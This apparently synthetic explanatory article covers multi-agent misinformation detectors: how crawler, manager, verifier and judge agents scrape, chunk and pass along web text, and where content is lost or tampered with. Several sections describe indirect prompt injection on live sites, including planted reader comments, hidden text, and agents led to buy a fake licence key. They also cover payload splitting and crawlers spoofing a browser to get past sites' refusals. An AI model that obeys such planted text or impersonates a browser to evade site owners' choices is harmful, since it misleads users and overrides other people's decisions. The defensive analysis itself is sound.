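# Multi-agent misinformation detection: how content is altered or attacked between crawler, manager and verifier agents

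## How crawler, manager and verifier agents share the work

Multi-agent misinformation detection uses several cooperating programs, most of them built around a large language model, to find false or misleading claims in online text. A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It becomes an agent when the software around it gives it a standing task, connects it to tools such as a web search or a database, and acts on its output without waiting for a person. "Misinformation" covers false or misleading content whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

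In the basic arrangement, a crawler agent fetches web pages, extracts their text and splits it into passages called chunks. A manager agent receives the chunks, decides where to send each one and reports the result to the user. A verifier agent judges whether a chunk contains misinformation. Each transfer of text, evidence or a verdict between agents is called a handoff. The verifier can judge only what reaches it, so even an excellent model can reach the wrong verdict if a crucial sentence was lost, or someone changed it, before the chunk arrived.

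On an invented news page from a town called Eastmere, the headline asks whether the tap water is safe after a fire at a paint factory. The first two paragraphs repeat a social media rumour that chemicals from the fire have poisoned the reservoir. The water authority's answer doesn't appear until the fifth paragraph, where the authority says that its staff tested the reservoir twice and found nothing, and that the reservoir is upstream of the factory. Several of the thirty or so reader comments below the article call the denial a cover-up. A sensible detector would warn about the false rumour and not flag the denial.

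### Why designers split the job

*Multi-agent Systems for Misinformation Lifecycle* (Gautam, 2025) gives engineering reasons to split the work among several agents, even though a single model could read the Eastmere page and answer in one step. Developers can test and tune each agent separately, replace one without rebuilding the rest, and save the expensive model for the step that needs it. A later agent may also catch an earlier one's mistake. These are expected benefits, since the paper proposes a design and reports no experiments.

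Avram, Lecu and Groza built a detector from four agents: a simple statistical classifier, a check against Wikipedia, a language model that looks for incoherence, and a tool that compares the claim with relations extracted from web pages. *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (2026) reports that the combination reached an accuracy of 0.953 and beat each agent working alone, which is some support for using several agents. However, that system combines its agents' verdicts, while a crawler, a manager and a verifier work in sequence. The other agents in that system can outvote one that misses the denial on the Eastmere page, but if a crawler misses it, every later agent works without the denial.

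Agents can also get worse at detecting misinformation when they communicate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAMAS* that agents which all receive the full input tend to settle on its dominant patterns, and that communication between them amplifies this bias. The unusual details that reveal a falsehood then get lost. *PAMAS* instead gives agents different perspectives and combines their results in layers, which adds more handoffs.

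### From web page to warning in one design

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) describe the simplest version of the crawler, manager and verifier arrangement in *Toward a Safer Web*. Their system is a browser plugin that reads the text of a page and warns the user about false claims. They refer to four agents but describe five, one of which is optional.

The crawler agent takes in a live web page, which may be a news article, a social media post, a set of customer reviews or a comment thread. It extracts the text, cuts it into chunks and sends them to the manager agent. Aldahoul and Zaki warn that during this handoff "the system remains vulnerable to the LLM-driven adversarial attacks". In these attacks, a language model disguises a false claim, for instance by translating it or rewriting it as a multiple-choice question. They do not say who would do this or where. A website owner could publish the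 text already disguised, or an intruder could alter the chunks after the crawler has cut them. The two cases would need different defences.

The manager agent can first send the chunk to the optional topic agent, which returns one or more of ten subject categories, such as "Health & Nutrition" or "Crime, Law & Public Safety". The manager then forwards the chunk and its categories to the verifier, which can save time by searching one part of its database instead of all of it. But if the Eastmere rumour is stored under health and the topic agent files the chunk under crime, the verifier searches the wrong part of the database.

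The verifier agent (the "misinformation detection agent" in the paper) uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches relevant documents from a database or the web and gives them to the language model along with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Here the documents are 5,000 English-language headlines that fact-checkers have already rated false. Aldahoul and Zaki collected them from Snopes and PolitiFact.

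To find the right headline, the verifier uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, produced by a model whose training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness, and the one in this design, is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so that only their direction counts. A value near 1 means that the texts are about nearly the same thing. The verifier passes only the highest-scoring headline, along with the chunk, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model must answer yes or no to whether the chunk matches this false headline in content, intent and meaning.

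The verifier therefore checks whether the chunk resembles a known falsehood, not whether the Eastmere reservoir is clean. If no fact-checker has covered the rumour yet, the closest headline will concern something else, and the chunk will pass as factual. If one has, the paragraph with the rumour and the paragraph with the denial will both be close to the stored headline, because they share most of their vocabulary. The verdict then depends on whether Llama can distinguish a repetition from a rebuttal. Aldahoul and Zaki made their test texts from single headlines, true or false, so their results don't show whether it can. Their experiments used translated, expanded and reworded headlines to test the verifier and the topic agent, but not the crawler, the manager or the judge.

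The verifier's reply to the manager contains only an identifier for the text and a status of True or False. It does not include the matched headline, so the manager cannot tell the user which known falsehood was detected. The meaning of the status is also unclear. In the description of the manager, True appears to mean that the chunk contains misinformation, but in the description of the experiments, True is the label given to a false headline that goes undetected. Anyone who builds from this paper should define the field before writing code.

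If the status indicates misinformation, the manager notifies the user. Aldahoul and Zaki give no rule for combining the verdicts on a dozen chunks into one verdict on a page. This omission matters for a page like Eastmere's, where some chunks are false and others correct them.

The judge agent acts last. It checks that every chunk reached the verifier and compares the verifier's output with the manager's. The judge treats the result as normal if the verifier flags misinformation and the manager sends a notice, or if the verifier finds nothing and the manager presents the content as verified. Otherwise, it reports a discrepancy for someone to inspect. Nobody has yet published a test of how well this judge works.

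### The same handoffs elsewhere

Two other designs use different names for similar steps. In Gautam's proposal, an indexer gathers trusted sources and cuts them into chunks, a classifier labels the type of misinformation, an extractor uses that label to search the index, and a corrector writes a correction from the ranked sources. A "verification agent" then checks the whole, so it resembles the judge agent, not the verifier. *Development and validation of a multi-agent AI pipeline for automated credibility assessment* (Elmitwalli, Mehegan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter pipeline for claims about tobacco. A content analyzer extracts and classifies the claim, a fact verifier searches sources such as the World Health Organization, and an evidence assessor gives a score from 0 to 100. In a test on 20 claims, the pipeline chose the same credibility level as human experts, out of five,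 for 70% of the claims, but it never used the lowest level, which the experts had given to two claims. In all three designs, an early label can steer a later search for evidence. In the tobacco pipeline, unlike in the plugin, the fact verifier passes on structured summaries instead of the documents, so the agent that sets the score depends on the fact verifier's reading of them.

### Loss, tampering and planted instructions

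Loss occurs when content drops out or weakens at a handoff with no attacker involved. The crawler may stop at a "read more" button, the cut between two chunks may fall just before the denial, or a summary may reduce two rounds of testing to "officials dispute the claim". Tampering is deliberate change, at a handoff or before it. An attacker might edit the stored chunk to remove the denial, or rewrite the rumour so that it no longer resembles the headline in the database.

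Accidental loss and a deliberate attack can look identical to the verifier, since in both cases it receives a chunk with a rumour and no denial, but they call for different work. Loss results from how the software normally behaves, so a builder can estimate it by running many ordinary pages through the pipeline and counting what survives. An attacker picks the page, the moment and the weakest handoff, so average performance on ordinary pages gives little idea of how the pipeline will perform under attack.

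An attacker can tamper with the system without having access to it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to examine as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, an attacker could use one of the thirty comments under the Eastmere article to ask any AI system reading the page for a favourable verdict. A human reader would scroll past the comment, or never notice it if it were in white type on a white background. The crawler would collect it, cut it into a chunk and send it on like any other comment, so the attack can succeed even when the handoff delivers the text unaltered.

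### Where an attacker can reach the pipeline

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest survey of these weak points. For a single model that reads a claim and answers, the survey covers three kinds of risk: attacks on the input, failures of the model's judgement, and the harm that follows when people or other software trust a bad output. Splitting the work among agents leaves all these risks in place and adds seven more targets. The right-hand column of the table below shows how each target applies to the Eastmere page.

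| Target | What the attacker tries to influence | Eastmere example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How the system divides the job and which tools it picks | The system checks that the factory burned, which is true, and never checks the water |
| Evidence | The documents that the verifier consults | A forged laboratory report appears online |
| Tools | Browsers, search services and databases | The website gives the crawler a different text from the one that readers get |
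| Communication | Messages between agents | The chunk with the denial changes on its way to the manager |
| Memory | What the system keeps from earlier cases | An old, wrong verdict on the rumour comes back as settled fact |
| Trust | The weight that the system gives to a source or an agent | A copycat site passes for the water authority |
| Decision policy | The rule that turns partial results into a verdict | Comments flood the page until most chunks call the denial a lie |

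The map gives no frequencies, and in part of it Wei and colleagues extend research on AI agents in general to misinformation detectors by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because these detectors also browse the web and call tools, but it doesn't show how often each attack would work against a given pipeline. Few of the papers Wei and colleagues reviewed studied language models as targets, though the number was rising. They found no defence in the misinformation literature aimed directly at manipulation of the retrieval step, where an attacker pushes false documents up the search results or crowds out good ones.

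The survey concludes that a better language model will not be enough. It calls for retrieval that takes account of provenance (the record of where a text came from and what happened to it on the way), secure tools, authentication of messages between agents, and audits of memory. The survey is less reliable on individual systems. It credits Aldahoul and Zaki with agents for claim analysis and evidence critique, but their paper describes neither.

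### How far agentic fact-checking is in use

By late 2026 this kind of system was in public use, most visibly on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, users propose notes that correct or add context to posts, and X shows a note widely only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. X has allowed AI note writers since September 2025. Two months later, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight bots contributed about 10% of notes. The news outlet Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

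Most of that output now comes from one system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own Community Writer, which in June 2026 produced 52% of the notes that raters judged helpful. Community Writer is also a chain of models. One ranks posts by the chance that a note on them will succeed, two others research the post and draft candidates, three filters reject weak drafts, and a final model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are rated poorly. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes from AI writers only. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the company behind the system, but Indicator's independent count supports the same conclusion.

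Outsiders run smaller versions. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a note writer for US election rumours in which several models triage, draft and check one another's work. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) had an agent check 82 photographs overnight and found the results brilliant, though they still needed human validation. He was judging a tool he built himself, and he gives no error count. He expects every fact-checker to be supervising such batches by the middle of 2027. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) compared their system more formally with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than a day old.

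Fact-checkers were more cautious at the start of the year. In a February survey of 141 organizations for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years, a smaller share than the year before. Because even a translation program counts as an AI tool, the 53.3% doesn't measure how many organizations run agents.

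In Community Notes, DiResta approves each machine-drafted note before it goes to a crowd of raters, who review it before it is shown to the public. Unapproved drafts still occasionally get out. CJR describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them. In the browser plugin, the manager sends its warning to the reader with no human review, only a check by another agent.

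## Scraping a page and cutting it into chunks

Every later agent in the pipeline works from the crawler agent's copy of the page. The crawler fetches and renders the page, extracts the text, separates the article from the comments, cuts the text into numbered chunks and sends them to the manager agent. Aldahoul and Zaki describe these steps in a few sentences. They call the chunks "manageable" but don't name an extractor, chunk size or cutting method, so anyone who builds their plugin has to choose these.

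Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, because the plugin's verifier treats any chunk that matches no known falsehood as factual. A blank page or an error message will therefore pass as factual unless the crawler reports that it couldn't read the article.

### Fetching the page

When a program requests a web page, it sends a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program. The site's owner, or a company that handles the site's traffic, can use that name to choose what to send back. Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) measured how often this happens. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 16 different names, within a minute or two and from the same network address. Requests under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher got the same page as a Chrome browser on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Refusal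 rates for eight AI names ranged from 18% to 28% of sites, compared with 0.5% for Firefox.

Builders can't predict these refusals from a site's robots.txt file, where owners publish their rules for automated visitors. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals AI fetchers received came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid the fetchers.

A crawler that identifies itself as an AI agent will therefore be refused by about a fifth of popular sites. If it claims to be Chrome, it gets past roughly 61% of the refusals, but it deceives owners who chose to keep AI agents out. A large AI company can do better because sites recognise its published network addresses. Anthropic's own fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to Chen and colleagues' imitation of it.

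A browser plugin can avoid the problem by reading the page that the user has already opened. *FakeZero* (2025) describes a detector for Facebook and X that works this way. It collects posts as they appear on screen, so it checks the text that the user sees. Its model runs on the user's device, which keeps private posts in the browser. But it can't check a page before someone opens it.

When a site refuses a crawler, it usually returns an error code, most often 403, which software can catch. Other refusals look like ordinary pages with a short notice or a puzzle for the visitor to solve, and an extractor may mistake the notice for the article. The crawler should check for such pages and report them as unread.

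Altered pages are rarer and harder to spot. Most of the alterations that Chen and colleagues found had little to do with AI, since a made-up research bot received altered pages on 2.9% of sites too. They reviewed the suspicious text by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. One, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a version of its pages containing a bank's sponsored copy. Press reports from the summer of 2026 describe the same practice at *Time*. A verifier that read this version would judge text that no human reader had seen.

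To find such text, the crawler can fetch the page once under its own name and at least twice as a browser, then look for passages that appear only in the first copy. It needs more than one browser copy because headlines and listings change between visits. When Chen and colleagues compared two Chrome copies, 7.2% of sites looked altered, almost as many as when they compared a Chrome copy with one fetched under an AI's name.

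### Rendering it

Many sites send a nearly empty page with a script that fills in the text once a browser runs it. A crawler that doesn't run the script misses that text. An automated browser does run it, but takes longer and is no less likely to be refused. Chen and colleagues found that 12.9% of the sites that served a normal browser refused their automated one, even though it identified itself as Chrome.

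*WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a benchmark of 2,008 web pages for testing text extractors, includes 23 of these script-only pages. An extractor gets full marks on them only if it returns nothing, because otherwise it would be returning menus and other clutter as the article. Returning nothing is right for an extractor, but the crawler then has to tell the manager that no text was found, so that the manager doesn't report the page as free of misinformation.

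Partial scraping failures are worse than complete ones because the result looks normal. If the Eastmere site loads the fourth and fifth paragraphs of an article about a poisoned reservoir only when a reader clicks "read more", a crawler that doesn't click will return the first three paragraphs as if they were the whole article.

### Extracting the text

An extractor keeps the main content of a page and removes menus, adverts, footers and other boilerplate. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) compares three ways to do this. General-purpose extractors apply the same rules to every site, such as keeping long blocks of text with few links, and they fail on unusual layouts. Parsers written for a single publisher are accurate, but someone has to maintain each one. A language model can read every page and pick out the article, but it is slow and expensive, and it may extract different text from the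 same page on different days.

Liu and Srikanth's system uses a language model once per publisher to locate the article and its details in the page's code, then extracts them with fixed rules. They report that it beats the other automatic extractors they tested and comes close to handwritten parsers. Fixed rules also make a detector easier to audit, because an auditor can rerun them on a saved page and get the same text.

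Foley compared 13 extractors. The main score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of extracted words that belong to the main content, with recall (R), the share of the main content that the extractor found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The six leading extractors scored between 0.87 and 0.93 out of 1 on news articles and similar pages. Foley built the top-scoring system and tuned it on these pages, but it also came first on 511 pages he had set aside. Most rule-based extractors took less than a tenth of a second per page. The two extractors that used language models took about 1.6 and 10.4 seconds on a data-centre chip, and neither beat the best rule-based system overall.

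A score of 0.93 is weak evidence that any particular sentence survived extraction. The median article in Foley's benchmark has about 9,700 characters, so losing a 150-character denial would lower an otherwise perfect F1 by less than 0.01. Foley also checked whether particular short phrases survived, which is closer to what a misinformation detector needs. Across all page types, the best extractor kept only 75.6% of them. Developers could run the same kind of test on a few hundred news pages, using denials, corrections and speakers' names as the phrases.

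Short labels, such as the word "Satire" above a story, are at particular risk of being removed during extraction. *jusText*, one of the older extractors described in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), decides which blocks of text to keep based on their length, their links and how many common words they contain. A one-word label doesn't resemble running prose by those measures.

### Text that visitors can't see

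An extractor may also return text that no visitor sees. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden instructions, lists several ways to conceal text on a page, including matching its colour to the background, telling the browser not to display it, and covering it with a picture. A crawler that follows a link to a PDF, such as a laboratory report, faces further problems. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows that a PDF can give a model different text from what is on screen even when nothing is hidden, because software may read the text in a different order or decode the fonts differently.

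People usually plant instructions for AI systems in hidden text, though much hidden text is harmless, such as collapsed menus and image descriptions for blind users. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of these instructions. A review of the matches confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other databases brought the total to 15,387. The true number is probably higher, since the search relied on known phrases and could miss other wordings and languages.

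Site owners had planted about four-fifths of the instructions in the crawl. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users, in places such as forum posts and blog comments, so the planted comment under the Eastmere article is a realistic but uncommon attack. Some owners wanted to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text, and others wanted to expose bots, so many of the instructions weren't attacks. On one site, 540 pages carried the instruction most relevant to fact-checking, which was to treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source.

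At least 13,483 of the 15,387 instructions were invisible to visitors. Most were in places that browsers never display, such as metadata. Khodayari and colleagues also counted low-contrast text as invisible, though a careful reader might have made out some of it. A crawler that passes on only the visible text would still remove most planted instructions before any later agent could read them. Stripping out the page's code but keeping all the words, including hidden ones, is the worst choice. Models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials with this plain text and in 1.1% with the original HTML, probably because the code contains clues that the text was hidden.

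### Planted instructions found on live sites in 2026

Google searched for planted instructions in monthly archives of two to three billion pages each and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests to AI summarizers and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise may have started from a small base.

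Most of Google's initial matches were false alarms, many of them research papers and security articles about the technique. A crawler that deleted every sentence resembling an instruction to an AI system would also cut sentences from honest reporting on the subject. It is safer to keep such sentences, mark them as suspicious and let a person or a later check decide.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two more deliberate campaigns, which the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid text off-screen or in metadata. One site posed as software documentation and directed coding agents to buy a worthless $3 licence key. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested paid. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and directed agents to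 treat the copy as the authoritative site. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler gave them the real one for comparison. The second campaign is closer to misinformation because it targets an agent's judgement of which source to believe.

To find most planted instructions, the crawler has to compare the page's full source with the words visible on screen. Comparing its copy of the page with a browser's copy won't reveal most of them. Among the sites that Chen and colleagues tested, 77 had pages with phrases typical of text addressed to AI, and 76 of those sent the same text to ordinary browsers. The experiment in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) used an automated browser that loaded each page and saved both the source and the visible text, which makes the first comparison possible.

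### Separating the article from the comments

Search engines treat comments as clutter under a news story but as main content on a forum. *ReScraper* (2026) follows this convention in its instructions for grading extractors, which count comments as main content on discussion pages. Under these instructions, an extractor could drop all thirty comments from the Eastmere page and still get full marks. Those comments may be worth keeping for misinformation detection, since rumours spread there.

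Extractors differ most on pages of this kind. In Foley's test, the six leading systems scored between 0.52 and 0.79 on forums, because some of them delete anything the page's code labels as a comment. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor called MinerU-HTML and reports that it scored 0.77 on conversational pages, compared with 0.58 for Trafilatura and 0.53 for Resiliparse, two widely used rule-based tools. Foley used different pages and a different measure, and got scores close to *AICC*'s for MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura but 0.76 for Resiliparse. Because the two benchmarks differ this much, a builder should test the candidates on the sites the detector will read.

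Foley's score also ignores word order, so an extractor can score well even if it merges the article with the comments. On the Eastmere page, "What a cover-up" would then follow the water authority's denial as if the reporter had written it. To prevent this, the crawler can extract the article and the comments separately and label each passage with its type, author and time. Gautam's proposal stores a title, author, domain and links with each text, but only for the trusted sources in its index, and the pages being checked need such labels at least as much.

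### Ways to cut the text

The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It is fast, but it often splits sentences. Sentence-based chunking moves each cut to the end of a sentence. Semantic chunking compares the embeddings of sentences to look for places where the topic changes.

Other methods try to carry context into each chunk. Software can repeat the page's title at the top of every chunk. In contextual chunking, a language model writes a short note explaining where each chunk fits in the document. In late chunking, an embedding model processes the whole document before it is split, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it.

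*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of chunking text, most of them with chunks of 512 tokens. The researchers cut up large collections of documents, searched them with test questions and measured how much of the relevant material appeared in the first 100 results. The table gives the percentages for one embedding model and collections of a million documents. The web collection is harder to search.

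| Method | Context that each chunk keeps | Web documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | A 25-token overlap with the next chunk | 57.09 | 94.68 |
| Sentence-based | Whole sentences and the overlap | 56.00 | 94.91 |
| Title added | The document's title | 57.27 | 94.95 |
| Semantic | Neighbouring sentences on the same topic | 48.00 | 93.51 |
| Late | The surrounding text, in the embedding only | 50.54 | 94.00 |
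| Contextual | A note written by a language model | Not tested | 94.30 |

The compute-intensive methods rarely beat the simple ones, and no method was best in every case. Caspari and colleagues recommend fixed-length chunks as the default for large collections, with titles added where they exist.

By contrast, Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that fixed-length chunking did worse than sentence-based and semantic chunking, which did equally well. They scored a small language model's answers to questions, which it answered from the chunks. Overlap between chunks brought no measurable benefit, and a 20% overlap produced a quarter more chunks to store.

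The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Caspari and colleagues count a search as successful if it finds any chunk from the right document, so cutting a sentence in half does little harm to their scores. But a model that has to write an answer from the cut text may well do worse. A verifier also relies on the chunk's content, so sentence-based chunking is the better starting point for a misinformation detector.

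Neither study tested misinformation detection. In both, a system searches many chunks and can retrieve a claim and its denial together even if they are in separate chunks. The plugin's verifier, however, judges each chunk alone, so context that doesn't improve search could still decide the verdict. Cost is also a weaker objection for the plugin. Caspari and colleagues estimate that contextual chunking would cost between $9.60 and $14.73 for 10,000 documents, which adds up for a collection of millions but comes to about a tenth of a cent for the one page a user is reading. The delay may be a bigger obstacle, because a model that writes 100 tokens a second would need about four seconds per document.

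The best chunk length depends on the embedding model. Aldahoul and Zaki report that their detector recognised true information more reliably in longer texts, which they attribute to the extra context. With OpenAI's embedding model, accuracy on true items rose from 85% for headlines to 95% for versions of about 500 words. But with the other two embedding models, accuracy on the 500-word versions was only about 79%, well below their accuracy on shorter texts.

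Some pages don't need cutting. At roughly four characters per token, the median article in Foley's benchmark has about 2,400 tokens. Bennani and Moslonka's small model began to give worse answers beyond about 2,500 tokens, and larger models can usually handle more. A detector could use short chunks to find a matching falsehood, then give the verifier's language model the whole article before it decides. This would need testing, but it would keep most claims and denials together. Discarding the excess text is the riskiest option. FakeZero cuts each social media post off after 280 tokens, and a news article cut there would often end before anyone had replied to the claim.

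### The Eastmere page, cut two ways

Suppose that the article, without its headline, has these 84 words:

> Chemicals from Monday's paint factory fire have poisoned Eastmere's reservoir, according to posts that residents have shared thousands of times. One resident wrote that the water authority had known since Monday night. The fire burned for six hours and destroyed two warehouses. Shops in the town sold out of bottled water by noon on Wednesday. The water authority denies that chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir. Its staff tested the water twice and found nothing, and the reservoir is upstream of the factory.

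One crawler joins the article and the comments and cuts the text every 60 words. Another keeps them separate, cuts at the end of a sentence before reaching 60 words, and labels each chunk.

| Chunk | Cut every 60 words | Cut at sentence ends, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first four paragraphs, then "The water authority denies that" | "Article, part 1 of 2. Headline: Is Eastmere's tap water safe after the paint factory fire?", then the first four paragraphs |
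| 2 | "chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir. Its staff tested the water twice and found nothing, and the reservoir is upstream of the factory. What a cover-up. My tap water smells of paint.", then 27 more words of comments | "Article, part 2 of 2. Headline: Is Eastmere's tap water safe after the paint factory fire? The water authority denies that chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir. Its staff tested the water twice and found nothing, and the reservoir is upstream of the factory." |
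| 3 | More comments, with nothing to mark them as comments | "Reader comment 1 of 30. What a cover-up. My tap water smells of paint." |

The 60-word cut turns the denial into a statement that the chemicals reached the reservoir. The verifier can't tell whose staff did the tests, and the comments seem to be part of the report. If the database contains the rumour, this chunk will resemble it closely, and the verifier may well flag the authority's correction as misinformation. A crawler that reads thousands of pages will sometimes cut in a place like this, although this example is contrived, since one more word earlier in the article would have moved the cut.

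The labelled version keeps the denial intact, but its first chunk still contains the rumour without the denial. The verifier would be right to flag the rumour, but a user who saw only the warning wouldn't learn that the same article corrects it. A contextual note written by a language model, such as "the water authority denies this later in the article", would help if it were accurate.

A cut can separate a quotation from its speaker in the same way. If a newspaper names a speaker once and then quotes them for three paragraphs, the later chunks may read like the newspaper's own claims. A satirical site may label itself only in a header or footer, which the extractor discards, or above the first paragraph, so only the first chunk carries the label. Repeating "satire" or the speaker's name on each chunk, as some systems do with the title, would prevent both problems if the crawler captured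 that information.

### Harmful content spread over several chunks

An attacker can also exploit the cuts. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes payload splitting, in which an attacker divides a harmful instruction into pieces that look harmless on their own. The instruction takes effect when a model reads the pieces together, for example when a recruitment system summarizes a whole CV. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studies whether agents will reassemble such an instruction when its parts are far apart in a long text.

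The plugin's verifier receives one chunk at a time, so it is unlikely to reassemble an instruction scattered across a page. The manager is more likely to do so if it reads or summarizes several chunks together.

A falsehood split across chunks is the greater danger for the verifier. *TopoGuard* (2026) describes a "split-knowledge attack" on RAG systems, in which each document is accurate or harmless but the combination leads to a harmful conclusion. Filters that score each document separately miss this attack, so *TopoGuard* proposes a filter that examines how the retrieved documents relate to one another. On a page like Eastmere's, one paragraph might correctly state that the factory stored solvents. Another, eight paragraphs later, might say that the authority closed a reservoir valve on Monday night, without mentioning that this was for routine maintenance. A reader would connect the two,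 but the verifier would find nothing false in either chunk, which is another reason to show it the whole article.

### What to record at capture

The crawler should save the page exactly as it arrived, before any other agent works on it, because web pages change. When Khodayari and colleagues rechecked in January 2026, about a third of the instructions that had been in ordinary page elements were gone. Without a saved copy, an auditor couldn't have shown that those instructions had existed. In *When the Source Attacks Back*, Dekens (2026) similarly advises people who investigate public sources online to treat every web page, PDF and spreadsheet as untrusted, and to preserve and inspect the original file.

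A useful record would contain the following:

| What to save | What an auditor can find with it |
|---|---|
| The raw page, including its response headers | Text that the extractor lost, and hidden instructions |
| The text visible in a browser | Differences between what people saw and what the verifier received |
| The time, final web address, status code and User-Agent | Refusals, redirects and pages altered for bots |
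| The extractor's name, version and settings | Whether the same page gives the same text again |
| A hash of the raw page and of each chunk | Changes made after capture |
| Each chunk's number, label, and start and end positions | Gaps, wrong order, and comments mixed into the article |
| The total number of chunks | Chunks that never arrived |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code. Someone who can also replace the stored hash can hide a change, unless the crawler signs the record.

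The positions make it possible to check automatically that the chunks cover the whole text. If the extracted text has n words and chunk i runs from position aᵢ to position bᵢ, then k chunks cover it completely when

a₁ = 0, bₖ = n, and aᵢ₊₁ ≤ bᵢ for every i from 1 to k − 1.

The first chunk starts at the beginning of the text, the last one finishes at the end, and each chunk in between starts at or before the point where the previous one ends. The two labelled chunks of the Eastmere article run from 0 to 55 and from 55 to 84. If the second is missing, the text stops at 55 instead of 84.

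Aldahoul and Zaki don't explain how the judge agent, which checks that every chunk reached the verifier, would get the expected number of chunks. The labelled version of the Eastmere page has 32 chunks, two from the article and one for each of the thirty comments. If the chunk with the denial is lost on its way to the manager, the manager forwards 31 chunks and the verifier returns 31 results, so a judge that compares only those two agents misses the loss. The crawler should therefore count the chunks as it cuts them and send the total directly to the judge. The total can't reveal a paragraph that the crawler lost before cutting, such as one behind a "read more" button. To find that, an auditor has to open the page in a browser and compare it with the extracted text.

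## Translated, summarized and reworded text at the crawler-to-manager handoff

Even when the chunk count is complete, the words inside the chunks may have changed. A crawler may translate a French page because its database of falsehoods is in English, or shorten a long article to save money. An attacker may reword a false claim to disguise it. In each case, the verifier judges text that differs from the original.

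Aldahoul and Zaki tested whether their plugin's verifier still recognises a known falsehood in a new form. It usually does, but this is much easier than detecting misinformation in general.

### How the test texts were made

Aldahoul and Zaki collected 20,950 headlines that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated false and 4,000 that they had rated true or mostly true. They then randomly sampled 5,000 of the false headlines and 2,000 of the true ones. They counted Snopes's "Unproven" rating as false, so some of the "known falsehoods" may be true.

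GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote every headline in three ways. One false headline in the sample claims that Australia was the first country to microchip its citizens. The model turned it into a multiple-choice question beginning with "why", with the false claim as one of the answers. It also expanded the headline into a paragraph, which it translated into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Finally, it turned the headline into an article of about 500 words. The detector then received each text with a request to answer the question, translate the paragraph into English or summarize the article.

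The longer versions contain invented details, such as the claim that the Australian chips hold health data. Aldahoul and Zaki consider this an advantage because such details make a falsehood more convincing. But GPT-4o mini expanded the true headlines in the same way, so some of the "true" test items may contain false statements.

### Llama with and without the database

Llama 3.1 8B first received the disguised texts without any database. To pass, it had to refuse the request and warn of misinformation, and another language model judged its responses. Llama complied with 97.72% of the multiple-choice requests and with all requests to summarize or to translate from French.

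The detector combines the same model with the database of 5,000 false headlines. In the table below, each cell gives the percentage of false items the detector caught, followed by the percentage of true items it let through. Each column shows results for one of three embedding models.

| Text given to the detector | OpenAI | Jina | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | 97.38 / 89.85 | 97.18 / 93.40 | 97.22 / 93.30 |
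| 500-word article | 99.30 / 95.15 | 99.38 / 78.78 | 99.44 / 78.60 |
| French paragraph | 97.72 / 87.25 | 96.40 / 93.65 | 97.24 / 92.65 |
| Arabic paragraph | 97.26 / 88.65 | 94.88 / 90.35 | 96.00 / 90.10 |
| Hindi paragraph | 95.20 / 87.40 | 95.36 / 88.24 | 96.88 / 87.30 |
| Chinese paragraph | 96.44 / 93.50 | 91.62 / 97.10 | 93.46 / 95.50 |
| Spanish paragraph | 97.90 / 90.90 | 96.60 / 93.30 | 97.34 / 92.75 |

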